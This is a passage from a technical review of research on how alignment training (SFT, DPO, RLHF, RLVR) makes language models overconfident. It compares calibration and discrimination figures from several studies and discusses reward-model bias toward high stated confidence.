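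Post-training made GPT-4's answer probabilities a worse guide to which answers were right, but it barely changed how many exam questions the model answered correctly. On the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam benchmark, the average score was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement, though OpenAI had not checked whether the test questions appeared in the post-training data.

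The plots became the standard evidence that RLHF damages calibration, but they compare only the beginning and end of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the fine-tuning before it. OpenAI also didn't report AUROC for either version, or whether a higher temperature would have restored calibration, as it had for Anthropic's policy.

### Open models

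In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They told each model to answer with a single letter, then divided the probability of the chosen letter by the combined probability of all four answer letters. The main test had 2,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). A second test used ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions).

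The table also shows each model's results at the single temperature that gave it the lowest ECE on separate questions. None of those questions came from ARC-Challenge, so the last column shows how well a temperature chosen on other data worked on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Accuracy, main test | ECE, main test | ECE after temperature change | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge ECE after temperature change |
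|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this was true of the Mistral model, which answered 63% of the questions correctly, its average confidence was about 83%.

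Xiao and colleagues also plotted the Tulu model's ECE at each stage of training. ECE rose after SFT and again after DPO, which suggests that preference training was not the only cause of the increase, at least in this model.

The paper calls poor calibration a "universal issue" among preference-trained models, but its experiments cannot support that because the team deliberately chose models with notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. The range of 14% to 20% therefore shows how bad the problem can get in models of this size and may not be typical of them.

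Vicuna is the only model in the set that the paper describes as trained with RLHF. According to the paper's appendix, however, its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. That is supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. The other three models were trained with DPO. These results are good evidence that fine-tuned chat models can be overconfident, but they do not measure the effects of the procedure in Ouyang and colleagues' paper.

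### Lost knowledge or a change of meaning

One interpretation of the GPT-4 plots is that alignment training makes a model lose information about how reliable its answers are. A base model gave a probability of 0.6 to a doubtful answer and 0.95 to a reliable one. The trained model gave nearly 1 to both, so it seems it can no longer distinguish them.

The alternative is that the probabilities used to reflect the model's beliefs and now reflect its choices. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 75% chance of having flu and must write down one diagnosis. The doctor will write "flu" every time for such a patient. An observer who saw this 100% rate might conclude that the doctor was overconfident, but the doctor still believes the chance is 75% and would say so if asked.

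A base model's probabilities are forecasts of the next piece of text. In a well-designed exam prompt, that is usually the right letter, so the forecast also works as an estimate of which answer is correct. RLHF trains a model to produce a highly rated answer, and the previous section showed that the best policy for this puts much more probability on the best option than a forecaster would. A calibration plot of the trained model would then mostly measure how consistently it picks the same letter. A model with 75% accuracy and 99% confidence would be unsurprising, and the gap would be no reason to infer that the model had forgotten anything.

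"Belief" is a loose term even for base models. The 52-billion-parameter model in Kadavath and colleagues' tests was well calibrated with ordinary answer options, but not when one of them was "none of the above". Rewording an option should not have mattered so much if the model's probabilities directly reflected what it believed. Those probabilities can estimate correctness well in one format and poorly in another.

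Measuring discrimination, or how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, can help distinguish the two interpretations. High discrimination in the answer probabilities would be strong evidence that training did not erase the model's knowledge of its own reliability. A lack of discrimination would fit both interpretations, because a model that had collapsed completely onto its choices would give them all a probability of nearly 1, even if it still had that knowledge in some other form.

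Anthropic's temperature adjustment indicates that the policy's probabilities still contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, although they overstated its certainty. A model can get a low ECE if its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but that would not explain why the same temperature worked on three evaluations, unless accuracy happened to be similar on all of them. Kadavath and colleagues also plotted calibration curves, which compare confidence and accuracy at many levels. These curves can follow the diagonal only if questions with higher adjusted confidence have higher accuracy.

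Adjusting the temperature corrected calibration less completely in the models that Xiao and colleagues tested. The best temperature left an ECE of between 0.06 and 0.11 on the main test, and barely helped OLMo 2 on ARC-Challenge. If the base models were well calibrated, training must have done more than sharpen their probabilities uniformly. It may have changed part of their order, or sharpened them more on some subjects than on others. ECE alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

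Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured discrimination directly in 14 chat models. They gave each model questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, in two phrasings, and recorded the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated, but they had much better discrimination, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. The table shows some of the results.

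| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 0.86 suggests that alignment training does not erase a model's knowledge of its own reliability. Falcon 7B's AUROC was close to chance, but the model answered only 29% of the questions correctly, so it may have had little such knowledge before the training.

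Plaut and colleagues also showed that a model's answer probabilities can be used to decide when it should decline to answer. Models earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and lost 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. The researchers used only 20 questions with known answers to choose the confidence below which a model should decline. This substantially improved the scores without correcting the probabilities.

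From their own results and those of Kadavath and colleagues, they concluded that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. It seems right that the information is not completely erased, but some may be lost, and they could not check this because they did not test the base versions of their models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR had the same accuracy but AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.60, so something besides accuracy affects how much information remains. Differences in fine-tuning or in the base models could be part of the reason.

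Very high confidence can also hide information from outside users. In tests of commercial models, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. The formula for converting logits into probabilities can never give exactly 1, so these values presumably reflect rounding. A user who receives 1.0 for nearly half the answers cannot rank those answers or separate them by applying a new temperature. GPT-4o's probabilities were still useful overall. After the researchers recalibrated them using questions with known answers, its ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark.

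*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tried to restore calibration with more training. The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning with GRPO, and fine-tuned it on correct answers from seven benchmarks and on examples in which it judged its own answers. The fine-tuned model had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. The researchers treat this as proof that supervised fine-tuning can restore confidence that reinforcement learning had degraded. It is weaker evidence that the model still knew which answers to doubt after reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuning covered the same tasks as the test and could have taught it this again.

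Another finding is evidence against treating a chat model's probabilities simply as its beliefs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. This attribution can affect what an assistant should say next, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

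These results make it unlikely that training completely erased the information in the more capable models. The idea that probabilities have come to describe choices explains the overconfidence well, but simply scaling up the logits would produce much the same measurements. A better test would compare the AUROC of a base model and its aligned version on the same questions. If it stayed the same, training would have changed only the scale of the probabilities, whereas a fall would mean that some of the information had been lost. None of the before-and-after comparisons from Anthropic, OpenAI or Xiao and colleagues includes AUROC.

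A change in what the probabilities mean can still cause harm. A program that accepts any answer with a probability above 0.95 will let through many more errors if it uses the aligned model, whether or not the model contains information that those answers are doubtful. Plaut and colleagues' method avoids this by using known answers to choose a threshold instead of taking the probabilities literally. Changing the temperature also doesn't necessarily make a model's language more cautious. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still used confident phrasing more often than hedged phrasing, even at the maximum temperature.

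### The lack of published figures

Calibration plots like those OpenAI published in 2023 remain unusual. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine model reports, including those for Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly released model. They describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also doesn't cover models released after it.

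The two researchers cite GPT-4's technical report for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. This widely repeated claim about modern chatbots thus rests heavily on one pair of plots in that report, and OpenAI described the model's training only in outline.

Independent researchers can download models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 and calculate the probabilities themselves, as Plaut and colleagues did for Llama 3. Closed models are harder to test because outsiders depend on what the developer's API returns. Plaut and colleagues could get probabilities for GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI's API, but not logits. Developers also rarely release the base versions of closed models, so outsiders may be able to show that a finished model is overconfident but not how much of the overconfidence came from alignment training.

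The old test also suits current models less well, because many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such a model has usually stated its answer in the reasoning before it reaches the final letter, so the letter's probability will be close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have gone another way. To repeat OpenAI's comparison, a developer would have to either suppress the reasoning, which tests the model in a way that few people use it, or measure confidence by some other means.

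Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the lack of calibration figures mainly to convention. They want every benchmark result reported with a calibration score, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. For multiple-choice and short-answer tests, this would add one column to a results table. They accept that open-ended answers are harder, because researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as the model's confidence or as a correct answer.

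## Which stage of training causes the overconfidence

OpenAI's before-and-after plots for GPT-4 can't show which part of post-training damaged the model's calibration. Researchers have since tested open models whose developers released both the base and finished versions, and in a few cases a copy from every stage in between. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model overconfident before any preference training begins. Preference training usually increases the overconfidence, even when another model supplied the preferences.

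### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The team measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer, and counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. The table gives each figure before and after tuning; the third column is calculated from the team's counts.

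| Model | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 52% → 42% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 46% → 38% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 55% → 46% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 58% → 48% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 51% → 43% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

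Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. LLaMA-3.1-8B made only about a fifth more errors overall, so lower accuracy cannot explain most of this increase. Part of it reflects a general rise in confidence, because the model's confident correct answers also increased, from 1,406 to 4,996. The share of confident answers that were wrong, which adjusts for that general rise, grew by a factor of 3 to 10.

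Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false. They looked for errors such as the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

Some of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) comes from lower accuracy. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 46%. If both versions of the model were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence rose from about 57% to 72%, and the drop in accuracy caused roughly 40% of the increase in ECE.

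Averaging over tokens also makes the 0.95 threshold easier to reach. A three-token answer with an average of 0.95 has an overall probability of only 0.86 (0.95³), so a calibrated model could be wrong on up to 14% of such answers. By that standard, a model with an error rate of 11% isn't clearly overconfident, but one with an error rate of 25% is.

The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper's figures disagree. The Mistral-7B base model made 97 confident errors in the main results but 63 in a later comparison, and the multiple for Qwen3-8B is 35 in one of these places and 10 in the other. In a breakdown by dataset, accuracy even rises after tuning, from 32% to 43% on PopQA for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The finding that confident errors increase is much more reliable than the size of the increase, because they rise sharply in every version of the results.

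### How much comes from the chat format

Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues removed the template from three tuned models and counted confident errors again.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with chat template | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
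| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Removing it eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. The template therefore accounts for most of the increase in Qwen and LLaMA, although the team attributed most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights.

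The control also changed more than the template. According to the paper's appendix, the base models' prompt included two worked examples, while the tuned models' plain prompt had none. Worked examples improved calibration in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, so their absence may explain part of the remaining gap.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave MMLU questions to six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using the same plain prompt for both versions. Tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and adding the chat template raised it by another 0.027. Accuracy improved at both steps, so lost accuracy can't explain these increases.

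The template's effect varied widely between model families. It added little for Qwen3-4B, where ECE rose from 0.043 in the base model to 0.240 after tuning and 0.242 with the template. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three figures were 0.066, 0.118 and 0.167, so the template caused about half of the increase. Llama models were the most sensitive to the template in both studies.

Models are more confident in answers presented as their own, which explains part of the template's effect. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a given answer was correct, presenting it as the model's own raised the average probability of "true" by 16 points. The template is hardly a separate cause, though, because its markers acquire their meaning during fine-tuning. Neither team tested how the markers affect a base model.

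### From base model to SFT, DPO and RLVR

The Allen Institute released a copy of Tülu 3 after each stage of training, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues asked each copy all 22,267 questions. They also measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the answer's first token.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
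| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident, including the last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which programs checked the answers. Each stage's share of the effect depends on the measure. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for a quarter of the rise in confident errors but almost half of the fall in entropy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) accounts for 46% of the rise in confident errors and 40% of the fall in entropy, and RLVR for 29% and 13%.

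The error counts probably overstate the effect of the later stages. If SFT raises the model's confidence in an answer from 0.60 to 0.90 and DPO then raises it to 0.96, the count attributes the whole change to DPO. Xiao and colleagues found that a Tülu model's ECE rose after SFT and again after DPO, which also suggests that both stages contribute.

A second series, based on Mistral-7B, looks very different. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT version 13 and the DPO version (called Zephyr) 655. Differences in answer length distort these counts, so the drop after SFT and the rise after DPO can't be taken at face value. The base model's answers averaged about 3 tokens, the SFT model's 10 to 13 and Zephyr's 29 to 41.

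Longer answers can have higher or lower average token probabilities. The SFT model answered in sentences, and small choices of wording pulled its average below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more high-confidence errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. In a very long answer, predictable words can keep the average high even when one word is doubtful. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and the rest are nearly certain, the geometric mean is about 0.67 for a 3-token answer and 0.96 for a 30-token answer. This effect may have inflated Zephyr's count.

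First-token entropy fell at both stages in this series too, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then 0.70. Answer length can still influence this measure, though Huang and colleagues treat it as one that length can't affect. A model that answers in sentences often begins with a word like "The", and its certainty about that word has little to do with its certainty about the fact. The Tülu series is better evidence because its answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage.

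### Where the confidence appears inside the network

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and makes its prediction from the last one. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the intermediate layers to see what they would predict. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the top two logits stayed near zero until about layer 26, then widened past 4 points within three layers. The model settled on its final token at about layer 28 for confident errors and layer 27 for confident correct answers.

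The base model followed nearly the same path. The team included only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, so a late rise to high confidence in both versions is not surprising. The probe therefore locates the layers where confidence appears but can't show which stage of training produced it. The only difference the paper reports between the versions is a much lower entropy at layer 16 in the tuned model, although elsewhere it describes both as undecided until layer 26.

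The team also trained simple classifiers to distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the model's internal values. At layer 31, the classifier's AUROC was 0.809 for the base model and 0.804 after ten passes of DPO, so the network evidently still contained information about which answers were wrong.

When the models were confidently wrong about a PopQA question, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 5 or 6. At least for the obscure subjects, tuning seems to have made the models surer of guesses about facts they had never learned.

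### Why fine-tuning on examples can harm or help

SFT made calibration worse in the Tülu series, even though it uses the same loss as base training, which in theory rewards calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues had found the same thing with LLaMA-7B three years earlier, in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023). They fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of Alpaca, a dataset written by a GPT model, and OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

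Fine-tuning generally raised ECE, and more passes over the data raised it further. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. The team suspects this is because Alpaca's examples were generated from only 175 seed tasks and so are very similar. After one pass over OpenAssistant, calibration on MMLU was better than in the base model, but it worsened quickly in later passes. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, prevented most of the harm to calibration.

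Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory that helps explain this pattern. Take all the questions on which a model gives its top answer a probability of c, counting every wording of that answer, and suppose it is right on a fraction a of them. Now multiply the probability of those wordings by e^τ and rescale. The average loss changes by

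$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau.$$

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, so unless confidence equals accuracy, a small adjustment in one direction will lower the loss. If c is 0.7 and a is 0.6, the best adjustment brings confidence down to 0.6 and cuts the average loss by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would improve its loss on new questions. They assume that base training finds these improvements when they are easy to learn.

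Base training usually stops before the loss on new text starts to rise, but SFT often continues past that point. Ouyang and colleagues' 16 passes over the data went well past it, and Zhu and colleagues' results also worsened with repeated passes. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration once the loss on new text is rising. Nor does it guarantee calibration on questions unlike the training data, so a model fitted to chat examples may lose calibration on exams.

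To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

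Direct answers matter because a model can make the adjustment only if it can predict its likely answers before writing the first word, which is hard when it has to reason first. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on maths problems were also miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the others give various wrong answers, the most common answer is right but the measured confidence is only 60%. Tuned models with written reasoning were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

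SFT can also repair calibration when its examples match the test, as it did in *Know When You're Wrong*. For comparison, the paper trained the same starting model with GRPO and with DPO on identical data.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

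The experiment supports the claim that training on rewards left most of the existing overconfidence in place, while SFT on suitable examples removed it. The researchers make a stronger claim, that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but ECE fell with both methods and only DPO lowered AUROC. GRPO lowered ECE by 0.028, which is about what its 2.4-point gain in accuracy would produce if the model's confidence had not changed.

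### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (January 2026) that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models". They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 questions for each of two tasks, commonsense reasoning and content moderation. They measured confidence as the probability of the final decision token, such as the letter B or the word "unsafe". On CommonsenseQA, the largest model had an ECE of 0.060 after SFT and 0.148 after RLVR, though its accuracy was higher after RLVR (84% against 81%).

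But the models were already overconfident before RLVR. The paper calls these starting models "base", but they had been through post-training, and the largest had an ECE of 0.168. In 64 outputs per question sampled from these models, between 95% and almost 100% of the final tokens had a probability above 0.99. RLVR can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and these models produced hardly any with moderate confidence.

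A further experiment explains why the probabilities were so extreme. The team took a question that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1, because its final token just repeated the conclusion of the reasoning. The SFT models wrote no reasoning, so their answer was not settled before the final token. The models being compared therefore differed in whether they reasoned in writing before answering, as well as in how they were trained.

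RLVR may raise confidence where it starts lower. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more confident during RLVR on maths problems, which worsened existing overconfidence, and results from the Tülu series suggest the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models remained miscalibrated after RLVR, and concluded that rewarding correct answers is not enough to calibrate confidence.

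The usual reward favours guessing over admitting doubt. If a right answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score answers in the same way, so developers who select models by benchmark results also favour confident guessing.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

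*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) made a different comparison, which favoured reinforcement learning. It compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems: SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning on checked answers, and on-policy distillation from the stronger model.

They measured confidence at each token as the average negative log probability of the k most likely candidates,

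$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \log p(v).$$

This number is high when one token has nearly all the probability. It can be used to rank answers, but because it can exceed 1, it can't be compared with the percentage of answers that are right.

The team first used the score before any reasoning to predict whether the model would solve a problem by majority vote. They then used it after reasoning to keep only the most confident 10% of attempts before voting. The figures are averages over four maths benchmarks.

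| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all attempts | Accuracy, vote of most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail than about those it would solve. After reasoning, it was the only model whose confidence clearly improved the vote. The size of the benefit is uncertain because over half of the average gain came from AIME 2025, a contest with just 30 problems, and there was no gain on AMC 2023.

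Using confidence to abandon weak attempts early, while the model was still reasoning, gave the clearest gains with the SFT model. With the token budget cut to 30%, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 19% to 27%, while the reinforcement learning model's rose only from 22% to 23%. The reinforcement learning model was at first almost equally confident in its right and wrong attempts, and a gap appeared only once it had committed to a line of reasoning. The distilled model started out more confident in its right attempts but ended up more confident in its wrong ones.

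These results are compatible with those of Yaldiz and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether the probability of the last token matched accuracy, while Li and colleagues tested whether average confidence over the whole solution ranked right attempts above wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a problem twice and gives its final answer a probability of 0.999 both times, but only one answer is right. The last token's probability is far too high and can't separate the two attempts. The right solution may still contain fewer uncertain steps, in which case its average confidence over all tokens would be higher and would help identify it, despite the model's extreme overconfidence in its final answers.

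### How much human feedback is to blame

Little of the overconfidence measured in these experiments comes from people comparing answers. In the Tülu series, between a quarter and a half of the change came from SFT, before any training on preferences. The DPO stage contributed somewhat less than half, and most of its preference data came from GPT-4o. A model also scored Zephyr's preference data, and RLVR uses no preference data.

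Zhu and colleagues ran the only experiment here that used PPO in the classic three-step sequence. They trained their Alpaca-trained model with PPO for three passes, and ECE did not clearly increase. This is weak evidence in favour of RLHF, however, because GPT-4 had ranked the answers, the model was already poorly calibrated, and the team used LoRA, which had limited the damage in their other experiments.

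Reward maximisation is better supported than human judgment as a cause of the overconfidence. The formula for the optimal policy implies sharper probabilities whoever supplies the scores, and confidence rose in the Tülu model both when a model judged the answers and when a program did. But SFT also did harm without maximising a reward, so reward maximisation can't be the whole explanation. Repeated training on a narrow set of examples can have a similar effect.

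Human judgments could still contribute separately to the overconfidence, for instance if raters prefer answers that sound certain. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train several copies of one SFT model with the same algorithm on the same pairs of answers, varying only who chose the better answer in each pair.

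## The confidence that models put into words

Overconfident answer probabilities might matter less if chatbots stated their confidence accurately, because most users see only the text. A model could in principle report an accurate 70% even after training had pushed the probability of its answer close to 1. Early experiments found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Later experiments found that alignment training inflates stated confidence too.

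### Asking for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. Many developers did not reveal token probabilities, so the team estimated answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. A GPT model judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

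The team tried several prompts for eliciting stated confidence. One asked for a single guess and the probability that it was right. Another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the team took the guess that the model rated most probable as its answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each method, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Answer probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
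|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Asking for one guess and a number lowered the average error by only about 14%, and slightly raised the error for Claude 1. Asking for four guesses nearly halved the average error. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model list alternatives rather than state a number. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider other answers first.

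The four-guess prompt mainly lowered the models' stated confidence and did little to improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The team measured separation as a model's accuracy on the questions it is surest of, averaged over all possible cutoffs. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.950 on TriviaQA with answer probabilities and 0.959 with four guesses. On SciQ, it scored 0.820 and 0.815, respectively.

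Labels such as "almost certain" and "likely" worked about as well as numbers once the team had used a survey of 123 people to convert them to probabilities. Having the model reason in writing first did not help. TruthfulQA remained difficult even with the four-guess prompt, with an ECE of 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.37 for Claude 1.

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities only in models that had already been through RLHF, so they couldn't tell whether RLHF had harmed the calibration of stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later asked base and tuned versions of six open models to state their confidence as percentages on MMLU questions. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with their chat templates. The tuned models' answer probabilities had an average ECE of 0.22, so their stated percentages were far worse calibrated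 than their answer probabilities, whereas Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence to be better calibrated.

The conflict probably comes from what each team asked. Tian and colleagues asked about the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. The probabilities of the four answer letters can't add up to more than one, so a high probability for B leaves little for the others, but four separately stated percentages don't have to add up to 100. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option as the model's own answer, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the model expressed them. A model can therefore give a reasonable number for its best guess and still rate several wrong answers as likely.

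### Reward models and high confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two open models before and after preference training: a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO, and Tülu 2 7B, trained with DPO. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) versions used a wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones.

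The team suspected that reward models favour answers with high confidence scores. They tested this on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score and appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In two tests, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score. In another, the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one.

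The table shows how often two models made each choice. ArmoRM is a reward model for PPO. Tülu 2 DPO is a language model, but the DPO formula turns its probabilities into rewards.

| Choice | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer over worse answer, no scores | 92% | 75% |
| High score over low, two copies of the better answer | 97% | 60% |
| High score over low, two copies of the worse answer | 87% | 59% |
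| Better answer with low score over worse answer with high score | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM gave the high-confidence copy more reward in 2,884 of 2,973 pairs of better answers and in 2,598 of 2,972 pairs of worse ones. A reward that encouraged calibration would favour the low confidence score on a bad answer. ArmoRM's bias was strong enough to outweigh answer quality, since it chose the better answer only 41% of the time when that answer carried the low confidence score. Tülu 2 DPO had a much weaker form of the same bias.

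Leng and colleagues suggest that this bias explains why RLHF makes models state higher confidence. They clearly demonstrated the bias, but the link to the models' behaviour is less certain. As they point out, the datasets used to train reward models generally contain no requests for confidence scores. ArmoRM had therefore probably never learned what people think of such scores, and it may have treated "Confidence: 2" like a poor mark. Ordinary PPO prompts seldom ask for confidence scores either, and a policy can't earn reward for a high score that it never writes. The bias would have to act on confident wording in general and then carry over to numbers. (The team's two modified versions of PPO, which a later section covers, do include requests for confidence.)

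### How raters and readers respond to hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* searched for phrases of doubt and certainty in four datasets of compared answers, one of them synthetic, that OpenAssistant had used to train an open reward model. Phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters preferred plain statements and evidently did not favour emphatic certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

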